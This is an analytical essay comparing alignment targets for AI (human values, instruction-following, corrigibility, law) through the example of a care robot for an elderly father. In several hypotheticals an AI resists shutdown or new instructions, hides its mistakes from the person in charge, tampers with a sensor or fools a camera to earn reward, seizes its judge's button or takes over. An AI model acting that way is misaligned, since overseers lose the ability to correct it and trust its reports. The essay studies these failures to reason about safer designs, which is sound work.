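In *Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable*, Armstrong concludes that making human values fully rigorous "is not value-free". He asks whether how we behave when drunk reveals our true values, and answers by asking whether you want it to. If someone's drunk and sober wishes differ, giving weight to the drunk ones is a decision, which the person will probably make while sober. A commenter recalled a legend about an ancient people who considered every major decision both drunk and sober and carried out only those they approved both times. Even that rule isn't neutral, because it favours leaving things as they are.

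Another commenter objected to forcing untidy human wishes into consistent values. He thought an AI should accept that people are incoherent and present the world to them in ways they would approve of. Armstrong answered that deciding how to do this is equivalent to choosing among the values. If people want an AI to preserve some of their vagueness, they have to say which, and the AI has to treat preserving it as one more value.

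He seems to be right wherever the evidence doesn't settle the answer. The impossibility theorems that Eckersley takes from ethicists describe principles that no ranking can satisfy together, and the planner and reward theorem shows that behaviour alone doesn't determine what somebody wants. In such cases, a method that produces an answer must add something that wasn't in the data. Calling this an error would imply that a more careful method could have avoided it.

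But the argument doesn't justify every choice built into a method. If the father has a settled view about the ice and the robot's weights override it, the robot is wrong about what he values. It is also a mistake to treat two raters' different answers as a conflict of values if they would agree once somebody explained the question. The developer can look for such cases by changing parts of the method that ought not to matter, such as the order of the questions, the scale of the scores or the list of plans, and checking whether the results change.

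If the robot behaves the same way through all of this, the arbitrary parts probably did no harm. If dropping Z from the list of plans switches the robot from following the father to keeping him in, the developer has decided the matter, perhaps without noticing. Someone had to decide, but the father has a better claim to do so than the developer.

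## Whether instructions, correction or law are easier targets than values

If somebody has to fill the gaps in people's values whichever learning method a developer uses, it may be better not to aim at values at all. The care robot could do what an authorised person tells it, let such a person correct it, or obey the law. It would not need a theory of what is good for the father. The argument for a change of target goes like this:

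1. Value statements are ambiguous and conflict with one another.
2. Some other target is less ambiguous and has fewer conflicts.
3. A target that is less ambiguous and has fewer conflicts is easier to specify.
4. So that other target is easier to specify than human values.

Plenty of evidence supports the first premise, such as the survey respondents who all asked for truthfulness but wanted different things. The second premise, that instructions and laws are less ambiguous than values, is harder to judge. The common objection that instructions and laws are ambiguous too doesn't refute it.

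The problem with the third premise is that a target can be easy to specify because it asks for too little or for the wrong thing. "Never let him leave the house" is much clearer than the daughter's request, but much worse. The conclusion is also only about specifying the target, and getting a system to adopt it is a separate problem.

A fair comparison means asking the same questions about every target: which key word needs interpreting, which parts can conflict, who settles doubts, and what harm a wrong interpretation could do. For human values, the key word in the father's case is "safe", and safety conflicts with independence. Nobody has the final say, because the daughter, the father and the developer can all claim it. A wrong interpretation could keep him indoors for years, with a robot that treats his complaints as mistakes.

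### Doing what the daughter says, as she means it

An instruction-following robot has to learn what people usually mean by their words, which is a narrower subject than what is good for them. Supporters of this target call the approach "do what I mean and check", and compare the robot to a good employee. Before preparing a report for the first time, she tells her boss which report she will write, where she will get the figures and when she will finish. If he tells her to set up a European office, she shows him the plan before she spends the budget. Even if she is certain that he wants a holiday, she doesn't clear his diary without asking. On the first icy morning, the robot might tell the daughter that it plans to follow her father to the shop, and ask whether she agrees.

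The main advantage of teaching an AI to follow instructions is that nobody has to decide today what it should do in every future situation. People can give new instructions as they learn more, and they can tell the AI to explain its plans or to stop. This works best if AI systems improve slowly enough for people to notice problems and act on them. Supporters also expect developers to choose this target whether or not it is the best one. Their reasons, which aren't evidence that the target is safe, are that customers want help with their own affairs and that the people who run AI companies would stay in charge.

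The obvious objection is that following an instruction "as she means it" still requires learning her values. If the daughter tells the robot to clear the kitchen counter, she doesn't mean for it to throw away her father's heart tablets. She doesn't say this, so the robot can only work it out from what she cares about. Critics add that a robot able to follow every order exactly as meant could also follow the order "do whatever is right", and would then need to know what is right. The daughter's original request comes close to that order. It is both an instruction and a value statement, so a robot that follows instructions has the same problem on the icy morning.

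The objection is sound for broad instructions but much weaker for narrow ones. To bring in the post, the robot needs to know a few of the daughter's wishes about letters and doors, but not how much risk she would accept to preserve her father's independence. She can also choose how broad her instructions are. After one bad morning, she might replace "keep him safe" with "phone me before he goes out if there is ice". "Ice" is a little vague, but far less so than "safe". If she has no settled view about the walks, she can form one as cases come up.

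But this takes her time, and she has to be available. When she doesn't answer the phone, the robot must either do nothing or guess what she would have said, which means inferring what she values. Misunderstandings will also add up. Supporters have claimed that language models already grasp what people mean more than 90 percent of the time. At exactly 90 percent, a robot that receives 20 instructions a day would misread two of them. If it misread only one in a thousand, it would still make a mistake about every 50 days. Most of these mistakes would be minor, such as getting the wrong biscuits, but some might be serious.

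### When instructions work against each other

Supporters of instruction-following have themselves pointed out that it can make a robot hard to stop. Suppose the daughter sends the robot to fetch coffee and then changes her mind. If the robot's only goal is to complete the last instruction it received, her new instruction would interfere with that goal, so the robot has a reason to avoid hearing it.

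If a developer makes the next instruction matter more to a robot than the last one, the robot has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't follow further instructions once it is off. The proposed fix is to rank the robot's goals, with shutting down when told to first, staying open to new instructions second, and carrying out the latest instruction third. Even supporters find this clumsy, though today's language models can rank several goals fairly well. The need for a ranking also means that "do as you are told" has parts that conflict, just as safety and independence do.

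It also isn't always clear whose instructions an AI should follow. The daughter may die or lose her phone, her brother may send the opposite order, or a fraudster may imitate her voice. People who know the right tricks can also often get current models to follow instructions that the models should refuse. The more strongly a developer trains a model to obey, the more damage this could do.

Developers also rarely train models only to obey. They train them to refuse harmful requests too, and the two aims can conflict. A system with a long memory could settle such a conflict one way, store its conclusion and keep applying it, which would change its effective target without anyone deciding to.

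The worst outcomes may come from instructions the robot understands correctly. If the daughter tells it to stop her father from phoning his solicitor, a robot that understands and obeys her will do more harm than one that gets confused, whereas a robot that had learned the right values would refuse.

### Correction as the only goal

Corrigibility is meant to avoid some of these problems by targeting an AI's relationship with the people in charge of it, instead of their latest order. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) proposes AI models whose overriding objective is to empower designated people to guide, correct and control them. Max Harms, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told Rob Wiblin in an interview that such an AI should have no moral values or other goals.

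His reason is that any other goal gives the AI a motive to resist correction. A robot built both to protect the father and to accept correction has a reason to avoid a correction that would make it protect him less, whereas one built only to accept correction does not.

Corrigibility also differs from simple obedience. Harms imagines a spaceship whose AI is repairing the life-support system when the captain tells it to shut down. An AI with a fixed rule to shut down at once might let the crew die. A corrigible one would explain the danger and offer to finish reassembling the system first. Similarly, if the daughter says "switch off" while the robot is holding her father's arm on the stairs, she almost certainly doesn't want it to let go.

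Harms claims that obedience, caution, openness and willingness to be shut down all follow from one simple idea, that the AI treats itself as a possibly flawed tool and helps certain people find and fix the flaws. Human values, by contrast, include joy, beauty, freedom and many other things, each with its own importance. Aliens who valued none of these might still want a corrigible AI. If Harms is right, the second premise is true by a wide margin.

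His evidence is mostly that researchers give similar descriptions of what a corrigible AI would do. This is weak support, since many of them have read one another's work. Harms has suggested studying whether people agree on what such an AI would do.

A stricter test is to write the idea down, which Harms tried to do. He proposed that the AI should maximise a person's power, roughly defined as

power = (how good the outcome is by values V, if the person's action expresses V) − (how good the outcome is by V, if the action expresses the person's real values),

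averaged over many possible values for both. The subtraction was there to give a person no power when their actions make no difference.

Suppose the father is equally likely to want a walk or a rest. An outcome scores 1 if V favours it, 0 if it is the other option, and −10 if it is a catastrophe. An obedient robot does whatever he asks for. The formula then gives 1 − 0 = 1 when V and his real wish differ, and 0 when they are the same because the two terms cancel, so the average is 0.5.

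Another robot can tell what he really wants. It obeys him when his request differs from his real wish, and causes a catastrophe when the two match. When V and his real wish differ, the formula gives 1 − (−10) = 11, so the average is 5.5. This robot scores far better than the obedient one, but it would nearly always cause the catastrophe, because people mostly ask for what they want.

Harms himself reported this flaw in 2025 and withdrew the formula. He added that none of the researchers who had read the formula seemed to have noticed the flaw. Removing the subtraction solves that problem but may create another, because an AI given an unclear order might gather resources that would be useful whatever the order meant. The failed formula shows that an idea that is simple in words can be hard to turn into a safe specification. It doesn't show that the idea itself is complicated, since people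 could add long before anyone wrote down axioms for arithmetic.

### What counts as manipulation, and who is in charge

A corrigible AI must not manipulate the people who correct it, or it could ensure that they never want to correct it. A commenter on *A broad basin of attraction around human values?*, a post by the researcher Wei Dai, describes an extreme case in which an AI fits everyone with a device that makes them ask for paperclips, then makes them as asked.

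Nearly everyone would call that manipulation, but a care robot would face less obvious cases every week. It would have to decide whether to stress the 299 safe walks in 300 or the one serious fall, and the wording may sway the daughter. It may also know that she will forbid the walks if it mentions the neighbour who broke her hip. Whether mentioning the neighbour is candid or manipulative depends on how relevant the accident is and how much weight fear deserves in such a decision. That is partly a moral question, so "manipulation" is a contested concept, as "safe" is.

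Harms could reply that the robot should do whatever leaves the daughter best able to correct it, which here means giving her both figures. That is a good rule for this case, but the robot can't tell her everything, so it must still choose what to mention and in what order. "Best able" is also open to interpretation, because more information may leave her more frightened and less able to think. Still, people agree that lying, threatening and hiding records are manipulation, and an AI that reliably avoided those would avoid much of the danger. The unclear cases therefore weaken the claim that there is a simple core, but don't refute it.

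Who counts as an authorised person seems a more serious question. Harms holds that it must be a particular person or group, not whoever has the password, because it makes no sense to be honest with a keyboard. He also distinguishes authorised people from ordinary users, whom the AI helps only in the ways authorised people have told it to. If the daughter is the authorised person, her father is a user in his own home and has only as much say as she gives him. Corrigibility can't determine whether this arrangement is right, because it is a rule for deferring to authorised people and doesn't cover how to choose them.

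Some mistakes about authority would be easy to repair. If an AI should answer to Alice, Bob and Carol jointly but thinks Alice alone is in charge, Alice can shut it down so that the three of them can fix it. Harms thinks the outcome could be worse if the AI defers to a future, wiser Alice, because it might then resist when the present Alice tries to switch it off. A robot that made this mistake about the daughter could dismiss the order she gives today as mere nervousness. Harms considers identifying the authorised person one of the weaker points of his proposal.

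He also accepts that a corrigible AI would do terrible things if told to. If someone asks it to build a biological weapon, it should check repeatedly that the person understands the consequences, and then build it. By the same logic, a robot told to lock the father in all winter would ask the daughter whether she was sure and then lock the door. Harms therefore wants a small group of wise people, perhaps five chosen by governments, to control the most powerful systems, with courts to handle disputes among them. Finding good people would then replace much of the problem of specifying good values.

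Harms told Wiblin in an October 2025 interview that there had been essentially no experiments on the proposal, which he called extremely dangerous but better than the alternatives. In the *AI Corrigibility Debate*, Jeremy Gillen doubted that aiming for corrigibility would make a superintelligent AI behave any better on an early attempt.

### Obeying the law

A community has already argued about the wording of its laws, and public institutions exist to interpret them. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Law-Following AI* that AI agents as competent as human experts at computer work could also do things that would be illegal if a person did them. They argue that developers should design such agents to obey the law. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) restates the proposal as a duty to refuse illegal acts even when they would benefit the person the agent works for.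 Under this proposal, the robot should refuse if the daughter tells it to forge her father's signature. Human employees already have the same duty, which stops employers from profiting by having others do harm on their behalf.

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) makes the broader case for law. In a democracy, laws come from public processes that people can take part in, whereas companies write their own model specifications. Courts test legal rules in real disputes, and their decisions build up into a detailed record, while a company that tells its model to "uphold fairness" may add only a few short examples. Laws also change as society does, so developers don't have to rewrite the target themselves, although engineers still have to get the changes into the system.

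On the icy morning, the law would settle part of the question. In many countries, a carer who locks a competent adult in his home against his will is breaking the law, which rules out locking the father in. But the law probably allows the robot to talk him out of his walk, follow him or let him go alone. Kolt and colleagues accept that law often does not address important moral questions, and call legal compliance a "lower bound" for good behaviour. A robot that stood in the cupboard all day might break no law. Law is clearer than human values partly because it leaves out much of what the daughter wanted.

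Even where the law applies, it often uses words such as "reasonable". If carers must take reasonable care, people will disagree about whether following a man across sheet ice is enough, much as they disagreed about "safe". A court could settle that, but usually only after he has fallen, so the robot has to predict the ruling before the walk. The developer also has to decide whether the robot should read laws by their wording or their purpose, and the five models that judged Anthropic's principles leaned towards purpose to different degrees.

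Laws can conflict too. A duty to report that a vulnerable person is in danger may clash with a duty to keep medical information private. Legal systems have ways to deal with this, such as putting a constitution above ordinary statutes. Conflicts are harder to resolve when several countries are involved. The father might live in Spain and his daughter in Canada, while the company is American and its servers are in Ireland. Kolt and colleagues list the location of the servers, developer, user and people affected among the possible grounds for choosing which country's law applies. They also ask whether legislators, courts, developers or users should make that choice. Many laws also depend on what a person intended, which may not make sense for a machine.

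Bad laws are the hardest case. Kolt and colleagues warn that strict compliance can be unjust or harmful, and that breaking the law is sometimes right, as in some acts of civil disobedience. The law itself also excuses some violations, so a robot that treated it as only a list of prohibitions would misread it. For example, if the father collapses and the nearest defibrillator is behind a neighbour's locked door, the robot may have a defence for breaking in.

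But suppose a government requires care robots to report old people who criticise it. A robot can't avoid the problem by doing nothing, because the law requires it to act. The developer could tell it to obey only legitimate laws, but people disagree about which laws are legitimate. The developer could instead list injustices the robot must never take part in, but that would be specifying values again.

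Researchers in this field don't claim to have solved these problems. O'Keefe and colleagues call their article "only a first step", and the *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describe the technology as "plausibly desirable". *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) calls it naïve to think that the legal order will adapt to superintelligence by itself.

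### The four targets side by side

| Target | Key word that needs a reading | Parts that can conflict | Who settles a doubt | Cost of a wrong reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human values | "Safe" | The father's safety and his independence | Nobody with an agreed right to do so | The robot may restrict him for years and treat his complaints as mistakes |
| Instruction-following | "Means", in "what she means" | Earlier and later orders, or orders from the daughter and her brother | The daughter, if the robot can reach her | Often one bad errand, which she can forbid next time, but a broken hip is permanent |
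| Corrigibility | "Manipulate" and "authorised" | Obeying at once and warning her first | The authorised person, except when the doubt is about who that is | Usually repairable, unless the mistake stops people from correcting the robot |
| Law | "Reasonable" and "legitimate" | Two statutes, or the laws of two countries | A court, often months later | Injury and a lawsuit, and every robot with the same reading may repeat the mistake |

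The second premise is partly true. Every target has a key word that reasonable people read differently, and each has parts that can conflict. Narrow instructions and many laws are clearer than the daughter's original request, but they cover less. The clearest difference is that instructions, correction and law usually come with a person or institution to settle doubts, and "human values" does not.

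### Mistakes that people can correct

Defenders of corrigibility can grant that their target is ambiguous and still prefer it, because they don't need the AI to understand everything correctly at the start. Wei Dai's post quotes Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, who argues that an AI pursuing a slightly wrong idea of what a person values has no reason to fix the error and may build other systems that share it. A corrigible AI with the same wrong idea still knows that the person would like its understanding to improve, so it helps to find the error. Christiano compares this to a broad basin, in which a ball rolls towards the bottom from many starting points.

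A simple model shows why this matters more than the number of mistakes at the start:

misreadings next month = misreadings this month × (1 − share corrected) + new misreadings.

Suppose the robot starts with 20 misreadings, the daughter corrects half of them each month, and two new ones appear. The number falls to 12, then 8, then 6, and settles near 4. But if one of the original 20 is that she doesn't want to hear about problems, she may correct none of them, and after a year the robot would have 44. A mistake about correction is therefore much worse than one about biscuits, which is why the doubtful cases of manipulation and authority matter so much.

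The argument also depends on people noticing the mistakes in time, and Harms has become less confident that they would. He compares AI developers to a mechanic who may stop an engine's grinding noise without fixing the fault. The mechanic would normally find out by driving the car, but with a very powerful AI, the first such test could be disastrous. Harms now thinks that developers would soon run out of visible faults to correct, long before their system was reliably corrigible, unless they had a much better theory of how its mind worked.

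Harms argues that learning human values would make a robot accept correction only if it got those values right. People value being able to correct their machines, so a robot that had learned their values correctly would let them. But if it had come to overrate the daughter's peace of mind, telling her about its mistake would upset her, and by its own standards it should keep quiet. An AI with correction as its only goal would have no such reason to hide the problem. This is a good argument for making correction a goal in its own right. It doesn't show that correction has to be the only goal, although every additional goal could give the AI a similar reason to hide mistakes.

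### Whether the robot would ask

Correcting a robot's mistake afterwards doesn't help a man who has already broken his hip, so much depends on whether the robot asks before it acts. Kolt and colleagues note that the law already requires human agents, such as employees, to sometimes seek clarification from the person they act for. They suggest testing how often AI assistants do so, and whether they exceed their authority in unfamiliar situations.

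Counting questions would not be enough, because a robot can ask constantly and still miss the unclear instructions that matter. Suppose the daughter and her father give it 20 instructions a day, two of them unclear, and it asks about 90 percent of the unclear ones and 10 percent of the clear ones. On an average day it asks 1.8 necessary questions and 1.8 unnecessary ones, and about once every five days it acts on an unclear instruction without asking. If it asked more readily, it would miss fewer unclear instructions, but the daughter might start approving everything without reading it.

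A useful test would therefore mix clear and unclear instructions, and record separately how often the AI asks about each. It would also need cases where the wording seems clear but the situation makes the instruction doubtful. "Take him to the shop as usual" is clear until the robot finds the pavement covered in ice. To know to ask, the robot has to recognise that the daughter probably wasn't thinking of ice when she spoke, which takes some knowledge of what she cares about. So value learning is still needed, but less of it, because the robot only has to know enough to suspect a problem.

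### Whether human values might correct themselves too

Wei Dai's *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* raises a difficulty for Christiano's argument. The person in charge may be wrong about what matters, and an AI that understands her perfectly will then act on her mistakes. Dai's examples include giving too much weight to a fashionable ideology, refusing to hear arguments against one's moral beliefs, and preferring advisers who agree. Powerful AI would also create new situations in which even careful people could make mistakes.

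Self-correction fixes the robot's mistakes about what the daughter wants, but not the daughter's own mistakes. If she is overprotective and never questions it, each correction she makes teaches the robot to keep her father indoors more effectively, and his life gets worse as the robot learns her wishes better.

Dai argues that calling a corrigible AI safe seems to require a second assumption, that the person and the AI together would move towards the right values even from a poor start. If human values correct themselves like that, a value-learning AI could also begin with a rough version of them and improve, so corrigibility would lose much of its advantage. If they don't, a corrigible AI may still lead to a bad outcome.

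One commenter thought that human values probably do have this property if people are careful enough. An AI could use its current best standards to find and remove mistakes in its own reasoning, then use the improved standards to find more. The commenter argued that broad principles of good reasoning are harder to get wrong than particular moral questions, and can be tested by whether they work in practice. Such an AI would resemble a corrigible one, but would defer to what people would think after more reflection instead of what they say now. It would therefore be less likely to adopt the daughter's prejudices but more likely to overrule her. Dai doubted that people would take enough care, since almost nobody was studying these questions.

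Another commenter argued that corrigibility keeps mistakes from becoming permanent, because a corrigible AI leaves people free to change their minds, whereas a value-learning AI might lock in its best guess. Dai answered that people who don't want to hear opposing arguments could make their mistakes permanent even if the AI's goals did not. With a value-learning AI, someone might at least inspect what it had learned and notice their unwillingness to listen.

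Each reply seems right about a different kind of person. If the daughter sometimes wonders whether she is being unfair to her father, a corrigible robot gives her time to reconsider. If she never wonders about this, the robot will keep doing what she says. A robot that had also learned something about her father's values might have a reason to raise the question with her.

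## Whether getting an AI to adopt any target is equally hard

Even if the robot knew the father's values, it might not act on them by speaking up for him. A human carer can know exactly what a patient wants and ignore him, and a machine might do the same.

People who say that all alignment targets are equally hard often run two claims together. One is that every target stated in words is ambiguous, which is true, but of some targets much more than others. The other is that every target is hard to instil, however clear it is. The argument for this second claim goes as follows:

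1. A capable AI will understand any target that people can explain to it.
2. The difficulty lies in making the AI pursue the target.
3. This difficulty does not depend on what the target is.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) holds something close to the second premise. In *What I mean by “alignment is in large part about making cognition aimable at all”* (2023), he says that most of the problem is pointing a powerful mind at anything at all, rather than deciding what to point it at. He expects the first artificial minds to be a tangle of improvised parts, with no separate goal that developers could simply replace. Their behaviour would depend on how they resolve the tensions among those parts. He thinks a superintelligent AI would eventually organise itself around one goal, but by then it would not let anyone change that goal.

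The post explains this view but does not argue for it. The view is also weaker than the third premise. Even if most of the difficulty is the same for every target, the rest may differ enough to affect which target a developer should choose.

### An AI that should only make diamond

To separate the problems caused by complicated values from those that affect simple goals too, Yudkowsky (2015), in *Diamond maximizer*, described an AI meant only to make as much diamond as possible. His definition, on the website Arbital, counts the carbon atoms that share bonds with exactly four other carbon atoms:

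score = total time that carbon atoms spend bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms.

The daughter and her neighbour could not disagree morally about this target. Yet Yudkowsky thought nobody could write a program to pursue it, even for a computer with practically unlimited power. He concluded that the complexity of human values can't be the only reason alignment is hard.

The challenge is to build an AI that cleanly pursues diamond and keeps doing so after it has thought about its own goals. Soares complains that people sometimes respond by proposing training methods that might make an AI care a little about diamonds in some contexts.

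A care robot with an equally plain target would face a similar problem. Suppose its makers want it only to keep the front door shut at night, and they reward it each morning if the door's sensor recorded no opening. After a thousand quiet nights, the robot may be aiming to keep the door shut or to keep the sensor from recording an opening, and the training record fits both aims equally well. The difference will show when the robot first finds that it can unplug the sensor. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* describes the same failure in an AI that aims to make its webcam show diamonds, which it can do by putting pictures of diamonds in front of the camera.

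The same page also describes an AI whose makers know about atoms but not about nuclei. The AI treats carbon as a basic ingredient of the world and can only consider worlds made of indivisible atoms. When its experiments reveal effects of nuclear physics, it concludes that its data come from a gigantic computer, itself made of indivisible atoms, that is simulating those effects. It then tries to make diamond in the imagined world outside the computer and ignores the carbon around it. A sensible agent would decide that carbon atoms had always had nuclei with six protons, and would carry on making diamond from them.

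However, this second failure is partly one of specification, because the makers didn't define carbon in terms that would still work after a new discovery. Their target is also less clear than it looked, since an AI that learns about neutrons has to decide whether carbon-14 counts as carbon. Arbital compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee counts as a person. Hart's point that a precise word can become unclear in an unforeseen case applies even to diamond. The thought experiment shows that the makers still have to get a target into the AI even when it is free of moral ambiguity, but it does not show that diamond and human values are equally hard to instil.

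Some targets may be easier to instil than others, because modern AI systems learn from human writing. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that language models have to learn what people mean by "honesty" and "helpfulness" very early in their training. He thinks this makes such concepts more likely to shape what the models aim at. By contrast, evolution could not have made our ancestors care about spreading their genes as such, since they had no concept of genes. On this view, a target that people write about constantly may be easier to instil than one they seldom mention.

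### What Barnett and MIRI disagreed about

In his 2007 essay "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes", Yudkowsky imagined a device that brings about whatever its owner specifies. The owner's mother is in a burning building, and he asks for her to be far from its centre. He wants her alive and unhurt but doesn't specify this, so the device might throw her out of the building.

Matthew Barnett argued in 2023 that language models had made this sort of mistake much easier to avoid. GPT-4 generally did what people intended rather than what they literally said, and it gave reasonable answers to ethical questions. Barnett said that MIRI had never expected a superintelligent AI to misunderstand people. His claim was about value identification, which he placed between understanding human values and caring about them. People solve that problem when they have a function they can consult to find out reliably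 how good any outcome is. An AI's understanding of human values isn't enough, because the AI might lie or stay silent.

Barnett thought GPT-4 was on its way to judging outcomes about as well as an average person, and that MIRI had expected this to be hard. As evidence, he quoted a 2016 paper in which Soares called human preferences complex and often contradictory, and said that extracting them safely would be "no easy task". In a 2017 talk, Soares used the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse tells a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. Soares called this "pretty realistic" as a fictional picture of AI. Barnett concluded that MIRI's researchers should now consider alignment easier than they once did.

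Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleague Rob Bensinger answered that the hard part had always been making an AI care about human values. Yudkowsky said the complexity of wishes mattered because it has to get into an AI's preferences, which is quite different from getting it into the AI's predictions. MIRI's side conceded that AI had learned to handle language earlier than they expected.

| Claim | Barnett | Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger |
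|---|---|---|
| A superintelligent AI would understand what people value | Yes | Yes |
| An AI can understand human values without caring about them | Yes | Yes |
| MIRI used to treat value identification as a major part of the problem | Yes | No |
| Solving it makes it much easier to get an AI to care | Yes, because the AI only has to care about what one function reports | No, because nobody knows how to make an AI care about any chosen thing |

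The third row concerns MIRI's history. The fourth matters for choosing a target, and the two sides returned to it in 2024. Yudkowsky objected that nobody can connect an AI directly to a function, because the function has to exist as some physical thing. If that thing is a person pressing a button, the AI might drug the person or build a robot to seize the button. Barnett replied that people could probably keep control of whatever judges the AI, because judging an answer is usually easier than producing one and tools with no goals of their own could help.

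Another exchange was about how much a good judge of outcomes would help. A critic of Barnett pointed out that "phone a stranger and ask what's good" is also a short instruction, but nobody thinks it solves alignment. Others answered that a stranger on the phone is slow and doesn't know the situation, whereas a language model could be part of the AI and inform each decision. Developers could also make the AI reason in text that people can read.

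Barnett seems right that specifying human values has become easier, but only where people agree. An average person's judgement is good enough in the burning building example. In the icy morning example, average people disagree about what is safe, so a single verdict from a model reflects only one of their interpretations. MIRI's side is right that even a perfect verdict would not determine what the robot itself aims to do.

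### Whether simple goals are as unlikely as complex ones

One commenter on the dispute showed how complexity could matter even if an AI understands everything. Suppose developers have no control over which goal a training process produces, so the goal is in effect a random string of N binary digits. The chance of getting one particular goal is then

1 / 2^N.

A goal that takes 20 binary digits to specify has about a one-in-a-million chance of arising by luck. A more complex goal is even less likely, but developers should not expect even the simple one to arise this way. This supports the view that every target is hard to instil.

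Counting the binary digits needed to specify a goal does not support the view that all goals are equally hard to get an AI to adopt. Suppose developers learn to fix 20 of the digits and chance decides the rest. They would then get a 20-digit goal every time and a 30-digit goal about once in 1,000 attempts. The number of digits needed also depends on which concepts the AI already has. If it has a good concept of what people call kind, "be kind" may need very few digits, though describing kindness from scratch would need millions.

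Another commenter doubted that the model fits real training at all. Machines now learn very complicated functions without trouble, and developers do not pick them at random. The commenter saw the remaining difficulty as getting the right function to serve as the AI's goal.

Yudkowsky seems to accept that content makes some difference. In the dispute with Barnett, he said that developers should want to instil concepts such as corrigibility or having little impact on the world. He thought these were missing from the training data because they aren't values that people have. A commenter replied that people do write about them, since "keep doing what these people say" is a familiar idea. If Yudkowsky is right, corrigibility may be harder to instil than kindness, even though Harms considers it a simpler idea.

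### How exact the target has to be

Human values would be an especially hard target if getting them slightly wrong were nearly as bad as getting them completely wrong. Yudkowsky defends this view in *Value is Fragile*. He imagines a mind that has almost every human value but lacks our dislike of repetition, so it fills the future with one excellent experience, repeated over and over. Another mind wants the feeling of making discoveries or helping friends, but doesn't care whether any of it really happens. A third makes real discoveries but doesn't care whether anybody is conscious to enjoy them. Yudkowsky claims that several different omissions would ruin the future, not that every omission would.

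In an earlier essay, Carlsmith looks for a more formal argument and finds the best candidate in a version of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it. Suppose a robot's only goal is to minimise the father's falls. Among ordinary plans, such as gritting the path or buying him better shoes, those that lead to fewer falls are usually better for him. But if the robot can consider every possible plan, the one with the fewest falls may be to keep him sedated in bed. The number of falls therefore becomes a less reliable measure of the father's good when the robot searches a much larger set of options.

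Carlsmith does not consider this conclusive, since nobody has shown in general when the two will differ. He also notes that the argument applies to people. Some of his friends would be content with endless repeated bliss, or with pleasant experiences that aren't real. If value is as fragile as Yudkowsky suggests, a future that fully satisfied these friends would be close to worthless to Carlsmith. By the same reasoning, nobody could trust their own later self after a book slightly changed their mind. Carlsmith accepts that AI systems may differ from people much more than people do from one another. But anyone who finds the conclusion absurd for people needs to explain how large a difference must be to be disastrous.

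Katja Grace doubts that an AI's values would be wrong in the way Yudkowsky describes. His examples leave out a whole value, as a person describing a face might forget to mention nostrils. A system that learns from thousands of photographs makes different mistakes, and the faces it generates mostly look right. Values learned from examples might likewise all be slightly wrong without anything essential missing.

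A commenter replied that an AI trying to maximise its learned idea of morality would look for the places where that idea is wrong. This is somewhat persuasive, because a system can recognise ordinary faces well and still give its highest score to a picture that no person would call a face. But the objection applies only if the AI searches hard for the highest score.

Grace's other doubt is about how quickly AI would gain power. Small errors are most dangerous if an AI takes over suddenly and keeps its values forever. If AI systems gain influence gradually, the outcome depends on whether people correct them faster than their influence grows. She points out that laws and social pressure already restrain companies and political processes whose aims differ from most people's. She regards the relative speeds of correction and growing influence as an empirical question and doesn't claim to know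 the answer.

Yudkowsky now puts less weight on fragility. In a comment that Carlsmith quotes, he says current technology is too poor to produce such a near miss. He expects an AI to learn something that roughly matches human values in training but leads to very different outcomes when the AI pursues it to the limit outside training. This worry is about instilling a target in an AI, and it could apply to instructions as well as values.

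### Why instructions may tolerate more error

Carlsmith's later essay criticises *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Soares. Carlsmith wrote the essay shortly before joining Anthropic, though he says he was speaking only for himself. He accepts for the sake of argument that today's methods will give AI systems strange motives, and that a world shaped as fully as possible by slightly wrong values would be nearly worthless. But he argues that developers don't need to build an AI that could safely run the world without correction, and could instead aim for one that follows instructions and rejects "rogue" actions, such as resisting shutdown or seizing power.

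His main reason is that this target applies to actions rather than to distant outcomes. An AI that refuses to lie checks whether each action it is considering is a lie, rules out those that are, and chooses among the rest on other grounds. It would refuse to lie now even if that led it to tell five lies later, because it isn't trying to minimise the number of lies in the world.

Carlsmith thinks a filter can be somewhat inaccurate and still work. He invents the concept of "schmonesty", which matches honesty in every case in an AI's training but differs in some others. An AI that cares about schmonesty may still be honest whenever it matters. Two people we can trust in ordinary life probably also disagree about what counts as honest in some far-fetched situations. Similarly, he says, a system with a slightly odd concept of a cat can still recognise cats in new photographs, but the oddity matters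 more if it has to create the most cat-like image possible.

Suppose a daughter tells her father's robot, "Never lock him in", and it learns a slightly wrong version that covers locks and bolts but not hiding his keys. If it is making his breakfast, the mistake makes no difference. But suppose she also tells it to minimize his falls this year. Of the 10,000 plans it considers, 5,000 would keep him in against his will, and its learned rule fails to exclude five of those. If it chose at random from the 5,005 remaining plans, it would pick a bad one about once in 1,000 times. But if those five also have the fewest falls, it will pick one of them every time.

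The numbers are invented, but they illustrate both Carlsmith's argument and what he considers one of its most serious problems. An AI that pursues a long-term outcome will tend to find the nearest harmful route that its rules don't block. Carlsmith accepts that people will want AI systems to pursue such outcomes, such as making money over several years. The AI must then give its rules enough weight to restrain it, but not so much that it becomes obsessed with avoiding the slightest risk of breaking one. He thinks developers can reduce the danger by limiting the harmful options available, giving many systems only short tasks, and having other AI systems look for gaps in the instructions.

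A commenter on his essay doubted that an AI would absorb the rules deeply enough. If developers mainly train an AI to get results, its most capable reasoning will be about results, and the rules may constrain it only superficially, in which case a smarter system would find ways around them.

Neither side has the general argument it needs. Carlsmith says he has seen arguments that slightly wrong values would ruin the future, but none that a slightly wrong idea of following instructions would probably lead an AI to try to seize power. He presents his own view as a guess. Still, the example of the keys shows that the same flaw in what a robot has learned can be harmless under one target and serious under another. This lowers the standard a developer has to reach when teaching an AI to follow instructions, which may matter just as much in practice as making instruction-following easier to instil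 in the narrow sense, which it doesn't do.

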